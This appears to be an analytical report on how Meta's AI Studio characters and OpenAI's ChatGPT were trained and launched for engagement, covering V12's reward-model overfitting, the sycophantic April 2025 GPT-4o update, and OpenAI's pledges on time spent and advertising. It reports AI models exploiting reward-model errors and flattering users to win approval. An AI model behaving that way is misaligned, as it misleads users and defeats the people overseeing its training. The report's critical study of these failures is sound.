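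The share of the characters' replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8. Between V2 and V8, the share that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so the characters got better at following instructions even as they were trained for engagement. The average reply became slightly shorter between V1 and V15, so the rise in engagement didn't come from longer replies.

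Some other abilities declined. On a test of basic programming, Meta's standard 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86%, V7 scored 67% and V14 scored 56%. On a test of difficult mathematics, the standard model scored 68%, V7 scored 50.5% and V14 scored 58.7%. These declines may matter little to people chatting with fictional characters. Meta's researchers tracked these tests to make sure the characters could still handle practical questions, and weren't aiming for top scores.

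### Why V12 failed

The reward model scored V12 as the best version yet on real users' conversations, rating its replies above V11's in 70.7% of comparisons. But in the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, a small but statistically significant loss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the score used as a proxy for engagement improved while engagement itself got worse.

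Meta's researchers blamed overfitting. They said reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply that the reward model couldn't judge reliably, and the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. There had been a warning sign in the internal conversations, where V12 won only 43.7% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the two rates should be treated as a warning. V12's failure was also one of their reasons for not using the predictions of user actions in reinforcement learning.

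The evidence for the 65% ceiling is thin. The researchers report that V13, V14 and V15 all respected it, but V14's win rate was 68.1% in their own results, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 also exceeded 65% and did well. The researchers may have meant a different reward model, which compares two replies directly, since V14's win rate on that model was only 64.0% and V12's was 66.8%. But one failure among eight versions is too little evidence to show where a safe limit lies. V12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the two rates, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for V14, the next largest.

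Monitoring the reward model can't catch every unwanted habit. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so using them couldn't raise the score. The chatbot's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Since many training conversations came from previous versions of the chatbot, a habit could pass from one version to the next without being rewarded.

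This kind of ceiling only guards against errors in the reward model's predictions of engagement, so it doesn't protect users if more engagement is bad for them.

### Safety checks without a wellbeing measure

Automated safety classifiers screen new characters, changes to existing ones, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and the system blocks whatever fails. People review uncertain cases and user-reported characters. Before release, each model must pass automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies.

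But the full table of results for all 15 versions doesn't include a rate of safety violations. The nearest measure is the rate of false refusals (refusals of harmless requests), which fell on internal conversations from 19.6% in V1 to 14.6% in V15. That is an improvement for users, but without a matching figure for harmful replies, an outsider can't tell whether the characters also became more willing to do things they should refuse.

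The table has no wellbeing measure either, a serious omission for a product that people use for romantic role-play, among other things.

Meta later paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide, in January 2026, while it developed a special version (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). According to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, teenagers can still use only Meta AI, not AI Studio characters.

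### Chatbots that send the first message

A company can also raise breadth without improving its chatbot's replies, by having the chatbot message people who have stopped writing to it. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) recounts a July 2025 Business Insider report that Meta was developing such messages for AI Studio characters with Alignerr, a data-labelling company.

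Alignerr called the work Project Omni. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project's guidelines said it would provide value to users and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". In one example, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" asks whether the user has found any new favourite soundtracks and offers to recommend something for their next movie night.

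Meta confirmed that it had tested follow-up messages, TechCentral.ie reported. A character could write first only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and it had to stop if the user ignored its first follow-up. It was also supposed to avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had raised them. Meta declined to say which of these features were already public, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*.

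Retention was therefore a stated goal of the project, but the reports don't show that it was used in training. Alignerr's freelancers checked whether the messages were relevant, friendly and within the rules. There is also no evidence that follow-up messages contributed to the gains in *CharacterFlywheel*, whose last version dates from March 2025.

Follow-up messages would still make breadth harder to interpret. If Ben, in the four-person example, replied to one on a day when he would otherwise not have opened the app, breadth would rise from 36% to 39%. That day would count the same as one on which he opened the app unprompted, even though a prompted visit is weaker evidence that he is satisfied.

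## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user ratings and daily return

Meta's researchers judged their characters by return visits because engagement was their stated aim. OpenAI adopted the same measure more gradually. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) trace the change to early 2023. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company that year to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial. Until then, OpenAI had cared whether its demonstrations impressed people, and some colleagues asked why it mattered if anyone used them.

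By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong confirmed to reporters that the company pays attention to whether users return, and said that returning shows ChatGPT is useful. But people can also return out of attachment. In early 2026, shortly before OpenAI was due to retire GPT-4o, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) quotes one admirer, who wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

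In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become absurdly sycophantic. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistakes on 2 May, and unnamed employees later gave reporters details that the company had left out.

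### LUPO: training on users' choices

OpenAI was apparently training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before April 2025. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to the same message and asks which is better. People involved in training told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that ChatGPT did this millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used the choices as a training signal. They called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

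Choices between paired replies avoid the problem Meta had with hearts, which came from separate conversations. A million choices also remove nearly all the random noise, measuring a preference to within about 0.1 percentage points. They don't remove bias, so if users slightly prefer flattery, the results will still reflect that preference.

The published reports don't give LUPO's formula. A reward model for paired choices usually gives each reply a score, r, so that:

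Pr(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If users pick the more flattering of two replies 60% of the time, the formula scores that reply about 0.4 points higher. A chatbot trained on that score does better by flattering every time than by flattering in 60% of its replies, unless another reward offsets the gain. A mild preference among a majority of users can therefore lead the chatbot to flatter everyone.

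Training on user feedback significantly increased the number of daily active users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), the Journal article reprinted by the Indian newspaper Mint. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump, but this is weak evidence of its size because the remark comes from a single unnamed source and includes no figure.

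The Journal reported that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so the gain didn't seem to come from a smarter model. Those versions may still have been more useful in ways the tests missed, such as by explaining things more clearly. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff to make better use of the signals.

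### The reward that OpenAI added in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained each update to GPT-4o. In post-training, engineers trained the model on examples of ideal replies and then with several rewards. When choosing the rewards, they considered whether replies were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The company didn't publish how much weight it gave each reward.

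The April update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the thumbs data had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also said this feedback is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

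Several changes that look harmless on their own can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid reply about the cereal cafe 0.2 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 0.1 points towards flattery. The candid reply still scores 0.1 points higher after any one change, but the flattering reply scores 0.1 points higher after all three, even though the primary reward is unchanged. OpenAI often tested adjustments separately before combining them, so its engineers could have missed such a shift until late in the process.

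Employees gave a simpler explanation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the failed update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two explanations are compatible, but neither is backed by a published experiment that isolates the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, unlike Meta's researchers, who changed only the weight on hearts.

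The new thumbs reward can't be the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, known internally as GG, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those updates included GG, which OpenAI kept to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. GG came out before the thumbs reward, so something else must have made it sycophantic. The earlier training on users' choices is an obvious candidate, but no public evidence settles whether it was the cause.

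### Four checks before launch

OpenAI describes four kinds of check that a new version of GPT-4o had to go through.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
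| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | None given separately |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, choices between paired replies, and "usage patterns" | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks included a specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI discouraged it in the Model Spec. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered attempts by users to misuse the chatbot, and the problem with this update was the chatbot's own behavior.

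The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching the risk the new reward had created. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, then checked it partly by counting them. If training teaches a chatbot to win approval by flattering people, a test that measures approval will make the flattery look like an improvement. Asking users to choose between replies doesn't solve this, because flattery can sway that choice too.

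### How HH won

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a comparison between versions that OpenAI left out of its own account. Engineers built many candidates for the April update, each trained slightly differently. They gave the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

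This is the strongest public evidence that return visits helped decide an OpenAI launch, but the four employees are unnamed, and the report doesn't give the size of the increase, the length of the test, or a definition of daily return. Daily return may have resembled Meta's measure of breadth.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. One member told the reporters that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing, but they differ on how clear the warning was.

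OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

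Users liked HH in the test but complained as soon as it was released, possibly because an average doesn't show how strongly people feel. If 60% of users slightly prefer a version and 40% can't stand it, that version still wins by 20 points. Users may also have changed their minds after comparing notes, since being called a genius is less flattering once they know the chatbot says it to everyone.

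OpenAI says it watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend before deciding to withdraw the update. It doesn't say that fewer people were returning, and a weekend would have been too short to learn much about retention. That measure, which had favoured HH, may still have looked good when OpenAI withdrew the update.

### Which measure did which job

The evidence for each role varies in strength, as the table shows.

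| Measure | Documented role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and thumbs down | Training signal and launch test | OpenAI |
| Choices between paired replies | Launch test | OpenAI |
| Choices between paired replies | Training signal for GPT-4o, under the name LUPO | Unnamed people involved in training, speaking to the Wall Street Journal |
| Daily return | Launch test | Four unnamed employees, speaking to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
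| Daily active users | Internal measure of how well training on user signals worked | Schechner and colleagues |
| Time spent | None | None |

OpenAI therefore used ratings in training, and used preference and daily return to choose which version to ship. Daily return could still influence later models, because engineers could reuse the training recipe behind a winning version even though OpenAI did new post-training for each update and didn't have to start from that version. The Journal described much the same process when it reported that engineers kept using user signals because GPT-4o had done so well with users.

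No public source shows that OpenAI used time spent to train the April update or to decide whether to launch it. But OpenAI didn't explain what it meant by "usage patterns", which could mean daily return alone or could also include minutes or messages.

HH's tendency to keep people talking probably made some conversations longer, but it doesn't settle the question. A chatbot could learn this habit from ratings alone, because asking users questions can raise ratings, as Eshuijs and colleagues found with simulated users.

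### The promised fixes

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain how it would measure that. Meta's researchers used retention to measure it in their work on hearts. If OpenAI did so too, the fix would give more weight to whether users came back, which had been one of the points in HH's favor.

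In its longer and more specific account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, made-up facts and problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release.

The sycophancy test appeared in August 2025 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document about the model's safety tests. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

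OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. This directly addresses April's problem by rewarding the model for not flattering users. It also makes the test less informative, because a model can learn to score well without losing the underlying tendency to flatter. The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations, but if the same grader produced them, they also miss any sycophancy it fails to detect.

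OpenAI also kept using user preferences in training. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that chooses which of several models answers each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users preferred a reply, when they switched models, and measured correctness. User preferences could therefore affect which model answered, even where they didn't change the models themselves.

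Later system cards cover related problems but leave out sycophancy. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The default model from August gave acceptable replies in 51% of cases, and the October update did so in 98%. This exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. By November, OpenAI's safety review before each launch included emotional reliance, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

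That document has no sycophancy score, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), from March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, has no section on sycophancy, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether ChatGPT has become more or less sycophantic since GPT-5. This matters because users still influence ChatGPT's manner. OpenAI wrote in its release announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), that the update, which focused on things like tone, "directly reflects user feedback". That could mean anything from reading complaints to training on ratings.

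The same documents contain some evidence on the promise to block launches. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, and OpenAI launched it while continuing to investigate. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm, as did the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that simulates long conversations with difficult users, the share of Sol's self-harm replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI launched both models, noting that its online experiments had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm.

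So OpenAI again launched a model after good results with real users, despite a warning from another test. This time the online experiments looked for the harm itself instead of asking whether users were pleased, which is an improvement. But such experiments are weak at detecting rare harms, and OpenAI warned of "wide error bars" in the GPT-5.1 document. If the old version gives a harmful reply in one conversation in 10,000, and each version in a test has 100,000 conversations, the old version would produce about 10 harmful replies and a version that was 50% worse would produce about 15. Chance alone could easily account for that difference.

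None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise. The company never promised to block every model that did worse on some test, and a blocked model would normally have no system card. OpenAI has since introduced tests that can block a release, but because of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities rather than concerns about flattery. The model had to go through these alignment tests before staff could widely use it as a coding agent, and the tests could stop its internal release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

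## OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it does not measure success by time spent

On 4 August 2025, three months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained how it judges ChatGPT's success in a short blog post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. In it, the company says it doesn't measure success by time spent. It also makes several other claims, some much easier to check than others.

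### Six claims about success

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks", it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. The table lists this and the post's other claims about success.

| Claim | Measurable quantity | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks | Minutes, clicks | Ruled out as a measure of success |
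| It cares more about whether people did what they came to do | Task completion, but with no method given | Main aim |
| It pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly | Active users or retention | Internal measure, with no stated target |
| People whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe for the long term | Subscriptions and how long they last | Business result |
| Less time in the product is often a sign that it worked | Minutes | None stated |
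| OpenAI's staff should feel reassured if someone they love turns to ChatGPT for support | None | A question for staff to ask themselves |

OpenAI doesn't mention training or A/B tests in any of these claims. The title refers to what OpenAI optimizes for, but the text discusses only how the company measures success and what it cares about and pays attention to. OpenAI could still use a metric it doesn't regard as success to decide what to launch or to train its models.

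OpenAI also did not deny that it records time spent. It must keep some record of session length, because on the same day it began showing reminders to people in long sessions. The phrase "care more" ranks time below another goal, so OpenAI may still care about time a little.

OpenAI ranks task completion highest, but it is the hardest of these measures to count. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who wants help preparing for a tough conversation with their boss. Whether ChatGPT helped depends on how the conversation went, which OpenAI usually can't see. Another example is a user who feels stuck and wants to untangle their thoughts, a task with no clear end. OpenAI said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, but didn't describe the method.

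Return visits, by contrast, are easy to count. When a company can barely measure one aim but can check another every day, the second is likely to decide internal disagreements. That seems to have happened in April, when employees said that daily return had helped the sycophantic version win.

Even if everyone ChatGPT helps decides to subscribe, a subscription doesn't show that ChatGPT helps the subscriber, because some people subscribe out of attachment to it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o a few days after the post, so many users objected that OpenAI brought the old model back for Plus subscribers.

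The remark about less time can't serve as a measure on its own, since people also spend less time when they give up. If OpenAI treated falling minutes as success, it would still be measuring success by time. The company also said that ChatGPT can now do some jobs while the user is elsewhere, such as booking a doctor's appointment or summarizing an inbox. For those jobs, minutes in the app are very weak evidence of success.

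### Shorter visits, more often

A company can ignore time spent and still pursue daily return. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) summarized the post as meaning that OpenAI measures success in return visits, not session duration. That summary omits task completion, but it describes the two countable measures correctly. They are related as follows:

minutes per month = days active × visits per day × minutes per visit

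Suppose someone uses ChatGPT once a day on 10 days a month, for 12 minutes per visit, or 120 minutes in total. After an update, they use it on 25 days a month but need only 6 minutes per visit, or 150 minutes in total. The shorter visits fit OpenAI's remark that less time is often a good sign. But the person now counts as a daily user on two and a half times as many days, and their total time has risen by 25%, even though OpenAI could truthfully say it never aimed for the extra minutes.

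The increase might be healthy. If ChatGPT answers questions faster, people have good reason to ask it more. But the same numbers would result if the update had made people uneasy about deciding anything without asking the chatbot first.

### The break reminders

In the pop-up reminders launched with the post, OpenAI tells users that they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. The two buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither label mentions ending the session.

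OpenAI didn't disclose how long a session had to be to trigger a reminder, and said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described them as notifications for people who use ChatGPT "in an extreme way", which suggests a high threshold. 9to5Mac noted that video streaming services and social networks have similar reminders, so the reminders don't set ChatGPT apart from products that compete for attention.

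OpenAI announced the break reminders without any test results. Clicks on "This was helpful" would show that people liked the message, but not whether they stopped chatting. OpenAI could run a better test by randomly withholding the reminders from some users in long sessions, then comparing how soon the two groups stopped and how they felt about their use some weeks later.

The reminders also don't lower the measure OpenAI says it watches, because someone who takes a break after an hour already counts as active that day. If the break leaves them less tired of the chatbot, they may be more likely to come back the next day. The reminders are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will give up some minutes of use, but no evidence that it would give up return visits.

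### How OpenAI's staff restated the claim

Turley made the strongest version of the claim in *Inside ChatGPT*, a podcast interview with Lenny Rachitsky recorded two days after the post and the day before GPT-5 launched. "We don't care at all how much time you spend in the product," he said, according to Refound's *Nick Turley*, a collection of quotations from his interviews. He said OpenAI's incentive was to solve people's problems so that they would subscribe.

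The following week, Turley told the journalist Alex Heath, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, that he had most wanted to make clear in the post that OpenAI's goal is not to keep people in the product. He regarded people calling ChatGPT their only and best friend as a side effect that OpenAI should take seriously and study.

Heath also suggested that OpenAI hadn't yet passed the test of whether staff would trust ChatGPT with someone they love. Turley replied that he couldn't say that with confidence, though the product had sometimes fallen short. They had no agreed measure that could settle the question.

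The interview does contain some evidence that OpenAI doesn't base every decision on usage figures. Turley said that growth in use was good after GPT-5's launch, yet the company restored GPT-4o because its most committed users were unhappy. He added that decisions driven by very short-term metrics usually ruin a product. But many of those users were paying customers, so a company that cared only about long-term subscriptions might have done the same.

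Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, apparently expressed similar caution about daily users. TBPN Digest's *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025) summarizes an interview from 7 August. According to the summary, Chen said that OpenAI treats optimizing for daily active users as a risk, and sees growth in daily users as a lagging indicator, a way to confirm afterwards whether earlier decisions were right. The summary's example of the danger is the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its April update.

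Companies use a launch test to decide whether to release an update, and a lagging indicator to confirm that decision later. If Chen's view was company policy in August, either the policy was new or the teams behind the April update hadn't followed it.

In BG2Pod's podcast episode *ChatGPT* (March 2026), an interviewer asked Turley to divide 100 points among the numbers on his dashboard, such as active users, paying subscribers and retention. Turley said of long-term retention that he "would put all my points there", because people who come back in three months must be getting their problems solved. He had just said that the true measure of success was whether ChatGPT helps people achieve their goals, and that no single number could capture it.

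Retention after three months is a better measure than daily use in one respect, because the appeal of flattery or novelty may have worn off by then. It still doesn't distinguish usefulness from attachment. It is also too slow for comparing two versions when a team releases updates every few weeks. The team needs a quicker substitute, and daily or weekly return is the obvious candidate.

Turley was especially proud of ChatGPT's retention curve, which shows the share of users who remain active over time. Such curves normally fall and then level off, but ChatGPT's "smiles" because it rises again as people who had left return months later. He thinks it takes people several months to discover what they can delegate to the chatbot. Seasonal changes in use could explain some of the rise, since he said that usage dropped in past summers, when many people were off work.

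Turley also said that web search and personalization had both made people come back more, and that OpenAI's researchers had worked out how to build them into the model through post-training. He said the company's recent models addressed user feedback methodically, and that this had also improved retention. So OpenAI does look at retention when it judges changes to its models, at least after release. Turley didn't say that retention was itself a reward in training.

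### What the Model Spec rules out

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec forbids OpenAI's models to pursue goals beyond their instructions and the Spec itself (OpenAI, 2025). The section "No other objectives" lists "revenue or upsell" for OpenAI as an example of a forbidden goal. It doesn't mention time or engagement, although its list of examples is explicitly incomplete.

The Spec illustrates the rule with a free user who is short of money and wonders whether to upgrade. A good reply compares the plans and explains that the free one may be enough, while a bad reply urges the person to pay. Outsiders can test whether ChatGPT follows the rule by asking it the same question.

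In the same month, OpenAI updated the Spec to say explicitly that models should support and respect users' real-world relationships, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. This works against increasing the time users spend with the chatbot by letting it replace their friends.

By March 2026, OpenAI was describing the "No other objectives" section of its Model Spec more broadly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the section as a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Turley had said that OpenAI doesn't care about time at all, but the word "non-beneficial" permits optimizing for time that benefits the user. OpenAI didn't explain how it distinguishes beneficial from non-beneficial time, which would require something like a wellbeing measure.

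This commitment is also harder to check than the rule about upgrades. OpenAI counts it among the promises that cover the company's intentions in training as well as behaviour that can be measured directly. The company has published tests of whether its models follow the Spec, but testing a model's replies can't show why OpenAI chose that model.

The Spec covers the model but not the whole product, so it leaves out features that bring people back by other means. One is Pulse, which gathers information for users without being asked. Turley described it to BG2Pod as a reversal in which the model prompts the user, and said he hoped ChatGPT would become more proactive.

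### How the business model changes the incentive

Turley also gave Heath an economic reason to believe the claim. He said OpenAI had no "particular incentive for you to maximize the time you spend in the product", because ChatGPT was free and people who liked it subscribed.

A simple formula shows when this is true:

monthly profit per user = fee + (advertising revenue per message − cost per message) × number of messages

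Suppose that every message costs OpenAI 1 cent to answer and that, on plans with advertising, one answer in five carries an advert that earns 10 cents, an average of 2 cents per message. These figures are invented, but the fees below are real prices for ChatGPT plans.

| Plan | Monthly profit at 300 messages | Monthly profit at 900 messages |
|---|---|---|
| $20 a month, no adverts | $17 | $11 |
| Free, no adverts | −$3 | −$9 |
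| Free, with adverts | $3 | $9 |
| $8 a month, with adverts | $11 | $17 |

If there are no adverts, Turley is right that extra messages only add costs, and they also use up scarce computing power. He told BG2Pod that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the models, are "zero sum", so OpenAI has to make hard choices about how to use them.

But this calculation covers only one month. If 10% of the lighter subscribers cancel each month, they stay for an average of 10 months and bring in $170 each. If only 5% of the heavier users cancel each month, they stay for an average of 20 months and bring in $220 each. The heavier users are more profitable overall whenever their monthly cancellation rate is below about 6.5%. A flat fee therefore discourages OpenAI from lengthening conversations for their own sake, but it still rewards the company for building habits that stop people from cancelling.

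The same applies to free users. In the example, someone who sends 900 messages costs OpenAI $6 a month more than someone who sends 300. If a subscriber is worth $170, OpenAI recovers the $6 when the extra use raises the person's chance of subscribing that month by about 3.5 percentage points. So even before it had adverts, OpenAI had a reason to want free users to make a habit of using ChatGPT.

Adverts make extra messages profitable only if they bring in more than the messages cost. At 4 cents per advert instead of 10, they would bring in an average of 0.8 cents per message, and OpenAI would again lose money on extra use.

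Charging by use would also change the incentive, because each additional message or task could bring in money. In its summary of an interview with Turley, BG2Pod calls a shift from unlimited subscriptions to usage-based pricing inevitable.

### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

Turley was cautious about adverts in August 2025. According to *The head of ChatGPT won’t rule out adding ads*, a news item about the Heath interview, he was "humble enough not to rule it out categorically" but thought that ChatGPT might not be suited to them. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts.

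OpenAI was under financial pressure. In *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, Olson (2026) reports that the company burned through about $8 billion of cash in 2025 and recalls that in 2024 Sam Altman described advertising as a last resort.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) restated the August pledge: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." SpaceDaily said this appeared to refer to Meta, TikTok and YouTube, which critics accuse of maximizing engagement to show more adverts.

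The new wording is stronger in one way, because "optimizing" plausibly includes launch tests and training, which the August post left out. It is also narrower, because it no longer mentions clicks. OpenAI may have meant clicks inside ChatGPT in August, but clicks matter more to a company that shows adverts, since advertisers often pay for them.

The pledge also doesn't cover the quantity that matters most in the calculation above. OpenAI planned to place adverts below answers, so its revenue would depend on how many answers people ask for and how many of those carry an advert. Someone who spends ten minutes reading an answer sees no more adverts than someone who reads it in one minute. OpenAI could therefore optimize for the number of messages people send, or for whether they return each day, without breaking its promise about time.

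Other principles limit the incentive. OpenAI promised that adverts wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. During the test, it would show no adverts to users it believed to be under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. A long conversation about loneliness would therefore earn no advertising revenue directly, but if it makes someone a daily user, OpenAI can still profit from adverts when they later ask about something like hot sauce.

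The advertising test began in the United States on 9 February 2026, and OpenAI extended it to Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. It covered logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the $8 plan. The more expensive plans still had no adverts.

### Hitzig's resignation and the case against the pledge

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models, resigned the day the test began. Two days later she explained why in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

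Hitzig accepts that models are expensive to run and that adverts can help pay for them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). But people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she calls these conversations an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She warns that using them for advertising creates a serious risk of manipulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reported that she also doesn't trust OpenAI to keep its promises. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, describes her fear that OpenAI's advertising strategy will repeat Facebook's mistakes.

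CIPPIC argues more generally that adverts give ChatGPT a second customer, the advertiser, who has more money than the user. The clinic expects a developer in that position to begin changing its users to suit advertisers, instead of adapting the product to its users.

In its January principles, published about three weeks before Hitzig resigned, OpenAI argued that adverts let more people use its better models, and that its long-term business depends on products people value enough to pay for. It promised never to sell users' data to advertisers, and to let people turn off personalized adverts and delete the data used for them. When the advert test began, OpenAI added that the revenue would help keep the free and Go plans fast and reliable, and that it aimed to maintain people's trust in ChatGPT for important and personal tasks.

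These promises address only part of Hitzig's objection. Keeping conversations private from advertisers doesn't stop OpenAI from using them itself, and OpenAI planned to match adverts to the user's current conversation. The ban on adverts near sensitive topics addresses the risk of manipulation more directly, but OpenAI described it as a rule for the test.

The record gives some support to Hitzig's doubts about whether OpenAI will keep its word. Turley's argument that the company had no incentive to maximize time spent relied on there being "no other angle" than subscriptions, but OpenAI announced adverts within five months. This broke no promise, because Turley had openly declined to rule them out. But his argument no longer applies to the free and Go users who see adverts. For those users, the claim that OpenAI does not measure success by time spent now depends on the company's word and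 whatever evidence it publishes.

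## OpenAI's usage targets after the statement

OpenAI's August 2025 statement gave no target for return visits. Journalists have since learned of several internal targets, which concern daily users, weekly users, a public leaderboard and, since December 2026, revenue. None of the reported targets concerns time spent.

### GPT-5's colder tone and the Code Orange

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model three days after the statement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it validated users less than GPT-4o did and pushed back more against delusional thinking, but that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the version that answers without first reasoning at length, on 3 October to respond better to people in distress.

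The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who had access to the company's Slack. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

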